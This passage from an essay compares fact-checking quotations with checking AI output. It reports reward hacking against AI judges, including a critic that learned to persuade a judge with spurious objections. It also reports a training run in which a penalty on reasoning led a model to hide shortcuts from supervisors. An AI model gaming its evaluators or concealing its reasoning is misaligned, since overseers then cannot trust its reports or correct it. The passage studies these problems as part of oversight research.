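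Another danger is that a model trained against an AI judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Researchers call this reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a critic to the training reduced the problem. It contrasts this result with a similar study of mathematical problems, in which answers became more accurate but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. An answer engine that invents a quotation usually isn't trying to get past a fact-checker, but a model that has practised against a checker thousands of times may have become good at doing so. Historians, journalists and fact-checkers have little experience with false material shaped to pass their checks, except in cases of deliberate forgery.

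### When there is no outside record

A quotation can be checked because someone spoke or wrote the words, and a record of that may survive independently of whoever quotes them. People who supervise AI also want to know why a model did something, and there may be no such record of that. Many models write out their reasoning before answering. This can reveal a great deal, but it is more text from the same model, so checking an answer against it is a little like checking Dell's claim about Voltaire's letter by asking Dell. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised this concern about the models of the time.

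A check on written reasoning can damage the evidence it relies on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

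If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, these are the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A supervisor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a fall of about 10 percent and might have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was not part of any model Google released. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

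Checks on Rosenbaum's manuscript also removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. Editing a manuscript doesn't change the model that wrote it, but training does, so a penalty in training can lead the model to produce more of whatever the penalty misses. Fact-checkers don't have this problem with most sources, because a newspaper from 1943 can't change in response to how someone reads it.

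Written reasoning may also become less complete, leaving out steps that a supervisor would then be unable to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

The analogy holds better for what a model did than for why it did it. A computer can log the files an agent opened and the commands it ran. If the agent can't alter the log, the log is an outside record, much like a recording of a speech. Google could count the silent shortcuts because they left traces in the model's solutions. Researchers can also test a model's reasons by experiment. Khan and Bhuyan did this with citations, though not on commercial answer engines.

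### What computer-checked proofs do differently

In mathematics, checking has kept up with AI much better. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step, regardless of how long the proof is or who wrote it and why, so nobody has to read the proof to know that its conclusion follows.

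A person still has to read the statement being proved and the definitions it relies on. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 minus 3 equals 0. A theorem that uses this operation may mean something different from what a reader would assume, and the kernel will still accept a correct proof of it. But a statement may be a few lines long even when its proof fills thousands of pages, so the person's share of the work stays small.

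Matching a quotation against a source the checker has offers the same advantages. The comparison is mechanical, and the checker doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the quotation. The other checks on quotations have no equivalent of the kernel. No fixed rules can settle whether a memoir is reliable or a comedian was joking, and a letter's absence from a catalogue is very weak evidence. Much of the work people want from AI, such as medical advice or a summary of a political dispute, is closer to these cases than to checking a theorem.

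Shi and colleagues propose that AI systems should produce evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can verify, even when those people couldn't have done the whole job themselves. An answer engine could do some of this by attaching to each statement the exact passage it relies on. Software would confirm that the passage is on the page, and the reader would only have to judge whether it supports the statement. If reading a passage took 20 seconds, someone could go through a 50-statement answer in about 17 minutes, compared with the several hours that journalists told the EBU a full check could take.

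That would remove most fabricated and altered quotations and make unsupported claims easier to spot. Readers still would not know whether the passage itself is right, so an engine could still pass on the *Bartlett's* footnote.
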